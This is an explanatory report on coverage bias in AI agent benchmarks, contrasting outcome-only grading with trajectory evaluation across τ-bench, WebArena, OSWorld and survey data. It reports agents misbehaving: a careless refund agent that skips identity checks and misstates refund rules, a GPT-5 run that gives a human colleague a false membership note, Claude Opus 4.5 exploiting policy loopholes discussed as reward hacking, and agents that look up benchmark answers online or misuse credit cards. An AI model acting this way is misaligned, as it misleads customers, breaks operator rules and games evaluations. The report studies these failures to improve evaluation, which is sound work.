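# Coverage Bias in AI Agent Benchmarks: Outcome Scores and the Neglect of Trajectories

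## What an agent benchmark scores and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it use tools over many steps. It might query a database, edit a file or click through a website, then use the result to choose its next action. Researchers and companies compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) observed in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that this rule typically concerns the result, such as whether the bug is gone or the order went through. Coverage bias is the resulting imbalance in what is known about agents. There are many measurements of whether agents finish their tasks, but far fewer of how they behave along the way, such as whether they ask before doing something irreversible, keep to the rules, or recover from their own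 mistakes.

### One refund, two runs

Suppose an airline lets an agent handle refunds by chat. A customer has two economy bookings, one to Boston and one to Denver, and wants to cancel the Boston trip and get the money back. The airline's rules are lightly adapted from the policy in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service work. A customer may cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it. After that, an economy booking can be cancelled only if the airline cancelled the flight or the customer has insurance that covers the reason. The agent must confirm the customer's identity and get an explicit yes before it changes anything. The cancellation tool doesn't enforce these rules, so an agent that ignores them can still cancel. The Boston booking is 20 hours old, so the customer is due a refund.

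A task consists of a request, a starting database and a criterion for success. A run is one attempt at a task, and its trajectory is the full record of that attempt, including messages, tool calls, tool results and intermediate states. The outcome is the state of the environment when the run ends, regardless of what the agent claims. In an example from Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent says "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader is the code, model or person that scores a run.

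In one run, the agent does what the airline would want:

1. It asks for the customer's ID and opens the profile.
2. It looks at both bookings and sees that the Boston one is less than a day old.
3. It explains the 24-hour rule, states the refund and asks for a yes.
4. It cancels Boston.

In another run, the same request goes like this:

1. The agent takes the name in the chat on trust and cancels the first booking it finds, which is Denver.
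2. It tells the customer that economy tickets are refundable right up to departure, which is false.
3. The customer happens to mention looking forward to Denver. The agent reinstates that booking, which works only because nobody has bought the seat in the meantime.
4. It cancels Boston without looking at the booking date.

Both runs leave the same database behind, with Denver active, Boston cancelled and a refund on its way to the original card. A grader that compares this database with the correct one passes both. (The example needs a tool for reinstating bookings, which τ-bench's own airline lacks, and a database that keeps only the current status. If the grader also compared a log of changes, the careless run would fail.)

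The pass correctly records that the customer got the right refund, but it doesn't reliably predict how the agent will handle the next customer. If that customer's booking is three days old and uninsured, the careless agent will probably refund it anyway. Anyone who knew the first customer's name could also have cancelled the trip.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term "corrupt success" for a run like this, which reaches the right outcome but breaks a rule or misinforms the user. They found many real examples in τ-bench. In one, a customer with a regular membership insisted on being a Gold member. The agent, running on GPT-5, looked up the profile, which listed the membership as "regular", but then passed the case to a human colleague with a note describing a Gold member. The run got full marks because the correct outcome was an unchanged database.

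Designers can build a grader that distinguishes such runs. In Anthropic's sample refund task, one check requires a resolved ticket and a processed refund, and another requires a call to an identity-verification tool. The careless run would fail the second check.

Every score also depends on the scaffold, the software that runs the model as an agent: its prompts, tools, retries and memory. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus this software, which it calls the harness, so a score applies to the two together. If the airline's scaffold had blocked the cancellation tool until an identity check succeeded, the same model could not have started the careless run as it did.

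### What four benchmarks check

According to *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026), SWE-bench Verified contains 500 human-validated tasks drawn from real GitHub issues in Python projects. The agent edits the code, and the grader runs the project's tests. The edit succeeds if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others.

For WebArena, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, and wrote 812 tasks for them. Depending on the task, a grading program compares the agent's answer with a reference, checks the web address where the agent finished, or looks for the required change in a page or the site's database. Some of these programs can read states from earlier in the run, but they use them to check whether the agent achieved the required result.

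*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024) sets 369 tasks on a real desktop computer. Each task has its own script that inspects files, settings and application data after the agent has stopped. One script checks whether Amazon's cookies are gone from the browser. The agent receives credit only at the final step, and it can also earn credit by correctly declaring a task infeasible.

τ-bench has 165 tasks in retail and airline service. Its reward is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1: whether the final database is identical to the annotated one, and whether the agent's messages contain the required information. In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to know how much money two different options would save. The agent passes if that return is the only change to the database and the strings "54.04" and "41.64" appear in its messages.

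Outcome graders also differ in how much of the final state they inspect. According to a comparison in *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across everyday apps, tests for unintended changes as well as for completion. Such a grader, or τ-bench's comparison of whole databases, would catch the Denver cancellation only if the agent had left it unrepaired, because a repaired cancellation doesn't show in the final state.

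### Scores over repeated runs

Agents vary from run to run, so evaluators often repeat each task. pass@1 is the average success rate on a single attempt. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k do. Take a task on which an agent succeeds three times in four:

- pass@1 = 0.75
- pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98
- pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 0.42

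pass@k suits work where someone can try several solutions and keep the one that functions. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where each attempt is a different person's refund.

A task's true success rate is unknown, so pass^k and pass@k have to be estimated from a sample of runs. If c out of n runs of a task succeed, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. The estimate for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). If three of four runs succeed, only one of the four possible sets of three runs contains no failure, so that task contributes 0.25 to pass^3. At a true success rate of 0.75, the true pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 0.42. Different samples of four runs at that rate give estimates of 0, 0.25 or 1, which average to about 0.42 over many samples.

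Raising a benchmark's average to the power k also gives the wrong pass^k when success rates vary across tasks. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its average is again 0.75, but its pass^3 is (1 + 0.125) / 2, or about 0.56, whereas 0.75^3 is about 0.42. In τ-bench's original experiments, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. With a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. So the model was reliable on some tasks and failed often or always on others, which the average doesn't show.

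Both measures still count outcomes, so an agent that behaved like the careless one and got lucky every time would have a perfect pass^k.

### Exercising a behaviour and scoring it

An axis is one kind of behaviour that a benchmark might measure, such as tool use or recovery from errors. A suite is a set of benchmarks or tasks that together support a claim about an agent. Its coverage is the set of axes it scores directly, not those its tasks merely require. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) grades coverage on a three-point scale. A benchmark gets 0 on an axis that it neither tests nor reports, 1 if its tasks exercise the behaviour without isolating it, and 2 if it directly scores or annotates the behaviour.

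One of the axes is control, meaning whether the agent acts, asks, refuses, stops, confirms or recovers at the right moments. WebArena and OSWorld score 1 on this axis because their tasks involve many such decisions but their reported score is task success. SWE-bench Verified also scores 1, because a patch can pass its tests whether or not the agent should have asked about an ambiguous issue first.

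τ-bench is harder to place. Mazaheri and Mazaheri give it a 2 on control, since it tests how agents deal with users and policies. That seems generous for at least one of the behaviours on the axis. The policy requires a yes from the customer before any change to the database, yet Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could process a return without one and still earn full reward. On confirmation alone, τ-bench deserves a 1. Yehudai and colleagues err in the other direction when they describe its metrics as overlooking policy violations. An agent that cancels an ineligible booking changes the database and fails. τ-bench scores the violations that leave a mark on the final database or on the required strings, and only exercises the rest.

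In the τ-bench paper, Yao and colleagues deleted the policy document from the agent's prompt and reran the tasks. GPT-4o's success rate on airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, so the airline score depends heavily on knowing the rules. On retail tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense, it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. A good retail score is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows written policy, even though every retail task includes a policy document.

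Coverage bias arises when a whole suite of benchmarks, or a whole literature, mostly measures the same few things, so that its scores carry little information about the others. These omissions aren't defects in any single benchmark, since nobody expects a test of bug-fixing to measure whether an agent asks permission.

### Missing measurements and wrong ones

Coverage bias is different from a grader that gets the outcome wrong. Zhu and colleagues use the term outcome validity for the requirement that a pass should truly indicate success, and they document many failures of it. Tests in SWE-bench Verified can miss edge cases, so that an incorrect patch passes. Flaws in WebArena's string matching inflated agents' performance by 5.2%. Errors also run against the agent. Anthropic describes a grader that expected "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". That was one of several faults in a benchmark called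 CORE-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 went from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed the bugs and switched to a less restrictive scaffold. (The guide does not separate the two effects.)

In all these cases, the grader scores the outcome incorrectly. It scores the outcome of the careless refund correctly, but the score doesn't account for the identity check, the false statement or the lucky repair.

The two problems need different fixes. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), WebArena-Verified, a corrected release of WebArena, has audited tasks and reference answers and deterministic graders. These changes make its success rate more trustworthy, but that rate still measures only outcomes, so even a perfect outcome grader would pass the careless refund.

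Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. Many of those tasks contain requests the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, so the correct result is an unchanged database. An agent that does nothing also produces that result. The grader checks the database correctly, but an agent can pass without reading the rules. Zhu and colleagues class this as a failure of task validity, which requires that only an agent with the relevant ability should be able to pass. One natural fix is to score the refusal itself, which would extend the benchmark's coverage.

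### Behaviours rather than topics

"Coverage" can also refer to subject matter, such as how many industries, occupations or kinds of software a suite includes. The survey by Yehudai and colleagues separates the two senses, sorting some benchmarks by application, such as web, software engineering, science and conversation, and others by capability, such as planning, tool use, self-reflection and memory. Coverage here refers to behaviour, and a suite can add many subjects without covering any more behaviour. *When Interfaces Speak* introduces UI-TAU Bench, which has ten domains, compared with two in τ-bench. The agent must also write a working interface where the customer enters the details of the request. The evaluation target is an exact match with the final database.

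## Why most agent benchmarks score outcomes

Benchmark designers score outcomes for six reasons. They describe three of these: code can check an end state, many paths to it are valid, and labelling steps takes expert work. The other three are inferences from how people build and use benchmarks. Testing recovery needs special environments, leaderboards and training favour a single number, and new benchmarks reuse the format of older ones.

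### Code can check an end state

A short program can compare a final database or a set of test results with what the task requires. The program costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result on the same data every time. Yao and colleagues give this as their reason for τ-bench's design. They write that trajectories for a single task vary so much that evaluation often needs end users to judge whether the agent solved the problem and domain experts to judge whether it followed the rules. τ-bench replaces both groups of judges with a comparison of databases.

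That comparison works only if each task has exactly one correct final database. If the simulated customer's instructions don't name a payment method, for example, the customer may choose different ones in different runs, and the final databases will differ. To prevent this, Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the trajectory, removed any ambiguity and tried again. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked every task with a low success rate. Designers do this work once, but people who judge trajectories have to start again with every new agent.

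Reading the logs of a large benchmark by hand takes far more time than checking outcomes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* covers 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 a run. At ten minutes a run, people would need about 3,600 hours to read the logs. The project instead used a language model to help inspect them, and found that some agents searched for the benchmark online rather than solving the task, and others misused credit cards when booking flights.

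Ease of checking probably also influences which tasks people write. Anthropic notes that automatic tests suit coding agents because it's generally easy to see whether software works, while experts may disagree about whether a research report is comprehensive. BrowseComp, a benchmark for research agents, avoids this problem by asking questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify.

### Many paths are valid

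Before WebArena, several benchmarks compared an agent's actions with a recorded sequence. Zhou and colleagues objected that this ignores whether the actions worked and rejects other ways of reaching the same goal, which nearly always exist for complex tasks, so they chose to check the result instead.

The number of valid paths grows quickly with the number of independent steps. Suppose a refund requires looking up the customer's profile, the booking and the refund rules, in any order. There are six possible orders, and a grader with one reference sequence fails five of them. With five such lookups, it fails 119 out of 120. Trajectory evaluators still mostly rely on a single reference path, according to *DynSTEER* (2026).

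Companies that build agents warn against checking for particular tool calls in a particular order. Anthropic's January 2026 guide describes this as a common instinct that produces brittle tests, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate. The guide advises that it's often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took".

Anthropic's guide still recommends paying attention to the trajectory. It advises partial credit for a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. It also tells teams to read transcripts regularly, and its sample refund task requires a call to an identity-verification tool. That requirement leaves the agent free to choose its other steps. An evaluator could also require the identity check to come before the refund and still let the agent do everything else in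 any order.

Mullen and Gunderman (2026), two Google engineers, make a similar distinction in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*. They recommend strict checks for simple tasks with one best solution, such as a test that requires a web search when a user asks about the weather. For complex tasks, they advise against enforcing a rigid tool sequence and suggest looser checks, such as having a language model judge whether the agent's steps solved the problem "successfully and safely". They call these checks outcome-based, but judging whether a step was safe means evaluating the trajectory.

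### The Opus 4.5 booking

Anthropic's guide illustrates the problem with a run by Claude Opus 4.5 on an airline task from τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to τ-bench. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, so the benchmark counts a refusal as the correct response. But the policy also lets any customer change cabin and allows flight changes in the higher cabins, so Opus 4.5 upgraded the customer first and then moved the flight. The benchmark scored this as a failure, but according to the guide the model had found a better solution for the user.

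The grader that failed Opus 4.5 checked the outcome, not the path. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), the airline score depends on the final database and the information given to the customer, as in τ-bench. Opus 4.5 reached an end state that the designers hadn't allowed for. A grader that matched a fixed reference path would also have rejected the upgrade, so the case counts against path matching. But it counts equally against accepting only one end state, which τ-bench's database comparison requires.

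Whether the solution was better depends on whose interests count, and Anthropic's own accounts differ. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls it insightful and legitimate, but concedes that in other contexts, clever ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking, where a model exploits a rule or a score in an unintended way. The model's system card, Anthropic's detailed report of its tests, is more critical and describes the behaviour as a gap between following the letter and the spirit of instructions. It also reports a second loophole, in which the model cancelled a booking and made a new one on the desired dates. The model stopped using the loopholes when Anthropic stated in the policy that no route to a change was acceptable.

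It is hard to tell a loophole from good service here. In the τ-bench paper's example, the agent should refuse to change a basic economy flight but offer to cancel and rebook it, presumably because that booking qualifies for cancellation.

Anthropic also ran a corrected version of the airline tasks. Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, and the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, rose from 70% to 77.4%. The corrections fixed several faults in task set-up and grading, so the loopholes explain only part of the change. Still, the corrections revealed a gap of about ten points between two models that had originally scored almost the same.

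It is still an open question whether a grader should penalise an agent for breaking a rule or taking a needless risk on the way to a good result. An airline that sells cheap, inflexible tickets may well consider the upgrade trick a breach of its policy, even if the customer is pleased. If so, it can write an explicit rule against the trick and check for violations separately, without prescribing the steps the agent must take.

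### Labelling steps takes expert work

In 2024, two benchmarks tried to score more than the end of a run without fixing a path. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, divided tasks into subgoals and measured how many the agent reached. To put a clean egg in the microwave, the agent must open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises its progress rate from 0 to 0.25. For a task with K subgoals, the progress rate after step t is

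r_t = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) · Σ_k f(s_i, g_k),

where f(s_i, g_k) is 1 if the state at step i matches subgoal k and 0 otherwise. For tasks where closeness to the goal is easy to measure, such as filling in a spreadsheet, they used the similarity between the current and final states instead.

The progress rate distinguished weak agents whose success rates were nearly the same. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b completed 2.1% and 3.9% of tasks, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. However, the progress rate is a poor measure of conduct. Because the formula takes a maximum, the rate never falls, so an agent that reached a subgoal and then did damage would keep its credit.

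*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis et al., 2024) defines events that must happen, called milestones, and events that must not, called minefields. In one scenario, a user wants to send a text message while the phone's mobile service is off. The agent has to turn on the service and look up the contact, in either order, before sending the message. Milestones impose an order only where it matters. The score is the average match with the milestones, but it drops to zero if the agent sets off a minefield. In another task, the agent has no way of finding out the current date, so calling a tool that calculates the time since a given date is a minefield. GPT-4 made up the date, called the tool and scored zero.

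Both methods depended on a lot of human work. For ToolSandbox, one expert created the 1,032 scenarios and another played the agent to test the milestones. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that milestones require deep knowledge of the tools and many rounds of revision, which makes the benchmark hard to scale up. They also left mandatory confirmation and authentication for later work, so the benchmark didn't address the identity check that the careless refund agent skipped. Ma and colleagues also list their reliance on human-annotated subgoals as a limitation. They considered using language models instead, but the models of the time couldn't produce accurate subgoals.

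People also have to agree on what the labels mean. For AgentBoard, four of the paper's authors rated how far the agent had got in 60 trajectories for each of eight tasks, without seeing the automatic scores. Their average ratings had a correlation above 0.95 with the progress rate on every task. People would probably find it harder to agree on whether a step was careless or whether the agent should have asked first, because that depends on what the user or the company would want.

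Neither method displaced the success rate, but later researchers adapted both ideas and used language models for much of the work. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), subgoals are short grading notes, and an LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) decides which ones the agent has met. This avoids the need to build a special checker for each dataset, but someone then has to check the judge. *MineExplorer* (2026), a benchmark set in the game Minecraft, has models draft the milestones, such as having an iron sword in the inventory. The models can then test their own rules by rebuilding the scene or running an agent through it. *GroundEval* (2026) cites AgentBoard among the works that established the case for evaluating trajectories, but notes that they focus on progress and the mechanics of tool use. Its own checks need no LLM judge and also cover matters such as whether the agent had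 access to the information it used.

### Testing recovery needs damaged environments

To score final states, a benchmark needs a clean starting point and a way to return to it. WebArena provides scripts that reset its websites to a fixed initial state. To compare how two agents recover from the same mistake, an evaluator also has to put both in the same damaged situation, with the same database, open pages and conversation so far. That requires software that can save a run partway through, introduce an error and restart from there.

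τ²-bench gives an idea of the effort. Each fault in its phone-support tasks needs code to create it, a set of actions that fix it and code to check the fix. If the fault is that airplane mode is on, one function turns it on, another turns it off and a third checks that the phone has service. The designers also confirmed that no task was solved before the last of its fixes. They built 15 groups of faults, combined them automatically into 2,285 tasks and selected 114. These tasks test whether an agent can repair a fault that was there when it arrived. Testing whether it can repair its own mistakes would also require a history in which it had made them.

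The obstacle is mostly effort, since ToolSandbox already stored a snapshot of its databases and the dialogue at every turn. No designer cited here gives this obstacle as a reason for scoring outcomes, and it better explains why recovery tests are rare than why designers chose outcome scores.

### One number for ranking and training

A single score lets a leaderboard rank agents. Suppose agent A completes 80% of its tasks and changes bookings without permission in 10% of its runs, while agent B completes 76% and does so in 2%. Ranking them on both measures requires deciding how much an unauthorised change matters, and an airline and a software company might decide differently. Ranking by success rate alone avoids that decision by giving conduct a weight of zero. Yao and colleagues use the average reward across tasks as their main metric to compare agents, but they don't say that leaderboards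 required it.

Benchmarks can report outcomes separately from how the agent reached them. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) records whether the agent reached the goal, kept to the process constraints and gathered enough evidence. Where all three apply, it sorts runs into success on all three, goal reached with a violation, goal reached without a violation but on insufficient evidence, and goal not reached. Five of its 24 task families have no process constraint, so their results can't reveal a violation. A single number is also hard to act on. Mullen and Gunderman describe developers who see a benchmark's overall result shift slightly and can't tell why.

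Outcome checkers may also be popular partly because of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train agents in interactive environments, and a program that checks whether a task succeeded can supply the reward. The field's vocabulary fits this explanation. Zhu and colleagues describe agent benchmarks as evaluating outcomes through "reward designs". Zhou and colleagues define WebArena's score as a reward function and give the environment an interface common in reinforcement learning.

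But a reward can depend on more than the outcome. In WebArena's formal definition, the reward function takes every action and intermediate state as input, so a grader could use it to score the path. Training requires a check that runs automatically many thousands of times, and outcome checks were the easiest to build. None of these papers gives training agents as the reason for choosing outcome scoring.

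### New benchmarks inherit old graders

*ClawTrack* (2026) lists 16 agent benchmarks, from SWE-bench to recent tests of personal assistants, and describes all of them as judging only the final state. That description is too broad, because one of the 16, API-Bank, evaluates agents turn by turn on predefined dialogues, according to Lu and colleagues. Still, the old and new benchmarks score agents in very similar ways.

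τ²-bench is the clearest example of a benchmark inheriting scoring methods from an earlier one. Barres and colleagues kept both of τ-bench's checks and added three more: conditions on the final state, statements about the conversation (such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue") and a check that the agent or user took each of the expected actions. The last two score the trajectory, but the new phone-support tasks use only the conditions on the final state.

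Shared software may encourage designers to reuse existing benchmark formats. Anthropic's guide describes Harbor, a framework that provides a standard format for tasks and graders and distributes benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench 2.0. Anyone who reuses an existing benchmark's format can skip much of the engineering. Even so, similarity between benchmarks is weak evidence of copying, because designers who want checks that are easy to run and want agents to be free to choose their own approach would arrive at similar graders independently.

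### The case for outcome scoring

Outcome scoring is still a reasonable choice. Users mostly want a result, such as a refund, a fixed bug or a completed order, and an outcome check tests for that result without relying on the agent's own account. Anyone can rerun the check and inspect its code. Outcome scores can be badly wrong, and Zhu and colleagues found flaws in tasks and graders that made performance estimates wrong by up to 100% in relative terms. But it is usually easier to find and correct such flaws than to settle a disagreement between judges about whether a step was sensible.

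Outcome scoring can also test much of an agent's conduct if designers write the right tasks. For example, the careless refund agent, which checks neither the booking date nor the customer's identity, would issue a wrong refund if the task involved an older, uninsured booking or an impostor. Defenders of outcome scoring can therefore argue that a suite that neglects a behaviour needs more varied tasks, and that nobody has to grade trajectories.

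Some experimental evidence supports this view. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) tests how well a run's visible final status and cost predict a result hidden from the evaluator, and how much adding a trajectory score improves the prediction. It measures prediction quality by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

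| Size of the agent's model | AUC from status and cost | Gain from adding the trajectory score (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.652 | 0.110 (0.039 to 0.183) |
| 8 billion | 0.862 | 0.020 (−0.009 to 0.050) |
| 14 billion | 0.836 | 0.012 (−0.003 to 0.028) |

For the two larger models, the trajectory score added little and possibly nothing. Its benefit was clear only where the visible outcome was a poor guide to the hidden result. This is a good reason not to use trajectory grading everywhere when the aim is to predict success. But the hidden result was itself an outcome, so the experiment doesn't measure what a trajectory score reveals about broken rules or unnecessary risks.

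Adding tasks also has limits. A new task exposes a bad habit only if someone has thought of the habit and it changes the final state. A database comparison would catch the careless agent's false statement about refunds only if the customer acted on it before the run ended.

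## What surveys of agent benchmarks have found

Five reviews from 2025 and 2026 have counted what agent benchmarks, or papers that evaluate agents, measure. The reviews used different samples and coding rules, so their percentages can't be meaningfully compared. Several of the counts also have errors or gaps that affect how reliable they are.

### Six kinds of behaviour in 15 benchmarks

The AgentAtlas audit of May 2026 is the closest thing to a direct count of coverage. Mazaheri and Mazaheri gave each of 15 benchmarks a 0, 1 or 2 on six axes, with a 2 reserved for behaviour that the benchmark scores or annotates directly. Besides control, the axes are tool use, security (resisting malicious content in tools and documents), trajectory (diagnosing where and how a run went wrong), memory, and efficiency (steps, time and cost). Adding up the scores in their table gives these totals:

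| Axis | Strong (2) | Partial (1) | Absent (0) | Strong, leaving out three sets of recorded runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 9 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Security | 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Trajectory | 3 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Control | 2 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Memory | 1 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Efficiency | 0 | 6 | 9 | 0 |

The last column matters because the three entries with strong trajectory coverage (AgentRx, ATBench and AgentProcessBench) are collections of labelled, recorded runs. They test whether someone can find the faults in another agent's run, and they can't be used to score how a new agent behaves. None of the other 12 benchmarks has strong trajectory coverage.

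That zero depends on a strict reading of the scale, though. ToolSandbox gets a 1 on trajectory because it lacks a full set of failure categories, but its milestones and minefields score events along the way, which seems to meet the written definition of a 2. SWE-bench Verified gets the same middle grade, although its grader only runs tests on the finished code.

The audit says even less about recovery, which is one of the six decisions that make up the control axis. A benchmark can get a 2 on control without scoring recovery at all. ToolSandbox has a 2, yet the table describes it as "not primarily a benchmark of stop/recover/refuse calibration". The audit also has no outcome axis, so it can show that direct scores for other behaviours are rare, but not how common outcome scores are by comparison.

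It is also somewhat unclear which benchmarks belong in the audit. The list in the paper's text includes OSWorld-Human, WebVoyager and *Ask or Assume?*, a study of clarifying questions, but the table has MCPSecBench, MCPTox and ATBench in their place. Elsewhere in the paper, Mazaheri and Mazaheri give control as the main axis of *Ask or Assume?* and efficiency as the main axis of OSWorld-Human. Scoring the benchmarks listed in the text might therefore have produced a 2 on efficiency and a third 2 on control, while security would have lost three of its four 2s.

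Mazaheri and Mazaheri say that their scores are judgements open to revision and that their audit did not use several independent annotators. With counts this small, changing one score can raise a count from zero to one. The broad pattern is less likely to change, since tool use has far more direct coverage than control, memory or efficiency under either list.

### How many benchmarks report only the outcome

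Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, did count outcome scoring. They reviewed 64 benchmarks for computer-using agents, robots and systems that combine the two, with a cut-off of 8 September 2026, and sorted them by what they report:

- 24 are outcome-only. They report end results such as task success, answer accuracy or the share of tests passed.
- 25 add measures such as progress, efficiency, cost or broken constraints, but these don't link performance to a specific ability.
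- 15 are process-diagnostic, meaning that at least one metric, annotation or failure category does make that link.

Of the 64 benchmarks in this sample, 40 report something besides the outcome, so the claim that most benchmarks score only the outcome is literally false here. However, about three-quarters offer little help in locating the cause of a failure. That share is higher among the 23 benchmarks for agents that work in software rather than through a body, only four of which are process-diagnostic.

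The boundary between the second and third groups doesn't match the idea of coverage used in this report. Counting broken constraints scores an agent's conduct directly, but it puts a benchmark in the second group. Safety-Gymnasium, for example, reports constraint violations alongside the task reward. More benchmarks than the 15 classed as process-diagnostic therefore score some part of an agent's behaviour. However, a benchmark needs only one diagnostic metric to enter the third group, even if every published comparison uses the success rate.

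The sample also represents software agents poorly. Forty-one of the benchmarks involve robots or simulated bodies. Of the other 23, three test question answering about images or video, three test predictions of what will happen next, and only 17 have an agent do a task. Those 17 don't include τ-bench or ToolSandbox. Chen and colleagues list the abilities each benchmark evaluates but not which of the three reporting groups it belongs to, so readers can't recalculate the split for those 17. They also report no measure of agreement between coders.

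*The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) surveyed papers rather than benchmarks. It screened 138 academic and industry publications from January 2023 to April 2025 and kept 84. Of these, 83% reported technical metrics, 53% safety or governance metrics, 30% economic metrics and 30% human-centred metrics such as trust or usability. Only 15% combined technical and human-centred metrics, and 5%, about four papers, followed a system over time.

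The 83% covers more than outcome scores, because the technical category includes response time, memory use and how closely an agent's tool calls match a reference, as well as task success. Recovery from errors counts as safety. A grade from another agent that has examined the run counts as human-centred, because it stands in for a human rating. A paper that scored every step of every run could therefore fall into any of three categories, depending on what it scored and who did the scoring.

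The percentages also contradict one another:

| Metric type | Academic papers | Industry papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 96% | 87% | 83% |
| Human-centred | 34% | 57% | 30% |
| Economic | 14% | 39% | 30% |

If every paper is either academic or industrial, the figure for all papers must lie between the academic and industry figures. The economic figure does, but the technical and human-centred figures are lower than both. On the same assumption, the 15% figure for papers with both technical and human-centred metrics is also too low. If 96% of academic papers have technical metrics and 34% have human-centred ones, at least 30% must have both (96 + 34 − 100 = 30). The minimum for industry papers is 44%, so the overall figure can't be below 30%.

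A third category of papers could reconcile the numbers only if it made up at least half the sample, and Jafari Meimandi and colleagues describe no such category. They may have mixed denominators, since the caption of one chart gives a total of 138, the number of papers screened, instead of 84. Finding out would require recounting the coded records. The 5% is also hard to check because none of the 15 questions in the coding checklist covers whether a study followed a system over time.

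Even with these caveats, technical metrics are much more common than human-centred ones in academic papers, in industry papers and overall. This supports the idea that evaluations favour what is easy to measure, but it is only indirect evidence that they favour outcomes over trajectories.

### Whether agents notice and repair mistakes

An agent usually has to notice a mistake before it can recover from it, and the careless refund agent noticed its mistake only by luck. Chen and colleagues looked for benchmarks that test this ability, which they call Verify. A benchmark counts only if the agent itself must judge from feedback whether its action succeeded. A grader that inspects the database afterwards tests the result but doesn't show whether the agent knew about it.

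Only three of the 64 benchmarks explicitly evaluate Verify (AgentStudio, RoboCerebra and AgenticLab), while 55 explicitly evaluate the agent's actions, 27 its perception and seven its planning. Five evaluate Anticipate, the ability to predict what an action will do, which an agent needs to avoid irreversible mistakes. All five evaluate models that predict future scenes or states, and none tests whether an agent uses its own prediction to choose a safer action.

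Benchmarks that score repair itself are even harder to find. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed work on execution provenance, the record of how evidence, tool results and earlier steps led to each claim or action. It grouped 25 benchmark entries into six families and rated each family on seven capabilities. None of the benchmarks scores whether a repair worked, so no family got the top rating for recovery.

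Three families get a middle rating for something close to recovery:

- Memory benchmarks test whether newer information replaces outdated items.
- Trace-debugging benchmarks test whether someone can locate the failure that needs repair.
- Security benchmarks test whether a system blocks an unsafe action before it happens.

The remaining families, which cover answers based on retrieved documents, general tool use and teams of agents, have nothing comparable. No family gets the top rating for labelled provenance relations. That rating requires a benchmark that labels at least three of nine kinds of link, such as which evidence supports a claim or which step triggered another.

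Each family gets the rating of its best member, which overstates the family's coverage. The security family, for example, has nine members and gets the top rating for memory because of one of them. But the rule also makes the gaps more convincing, because a low rating means that no member covers the capability.

Wang and colleagues started from 15 works on subjects such as provenance, tool safety and debugging, and followed citations in both directions. They looked for work that records or evaluates intermediate steps and left out methods tested only on final answers, so their catalogue can't show what share of all benchmarks scores only outcomes. This selection makes the lack of recovery scores more surprising, since these are benchmarks where one would expect to find them. Many also provide the raw material for such scores, as 16 of the 25 entries get the top mark for making run records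 available.

Still, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the gap applies to their catalogue and not to the whole literature. The 25 benchmarks don't include AgenticLab, from Chen and colleagues' sample, which disturbs a robot's surroundings during a task and evaluates how it replans. Wang and colleagues also coded the benchmarks jointly, without an independent second coder, so they have no figure for agreement between coders.

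Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, found a related gap in 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. One of their ten risk categories is robustness, which includes early mistakes that spread through later steps. Seven benchmarks touch on robustness but none has it as a main target, while every other category is the main target of at least three. Robustness is broader than recovery, as it also covers invented facts and inconsistent behaviour when someone rewords a request. Few of these benchmarks are therefore likely to test recovery.

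### Safety benchmarks have a different tilt

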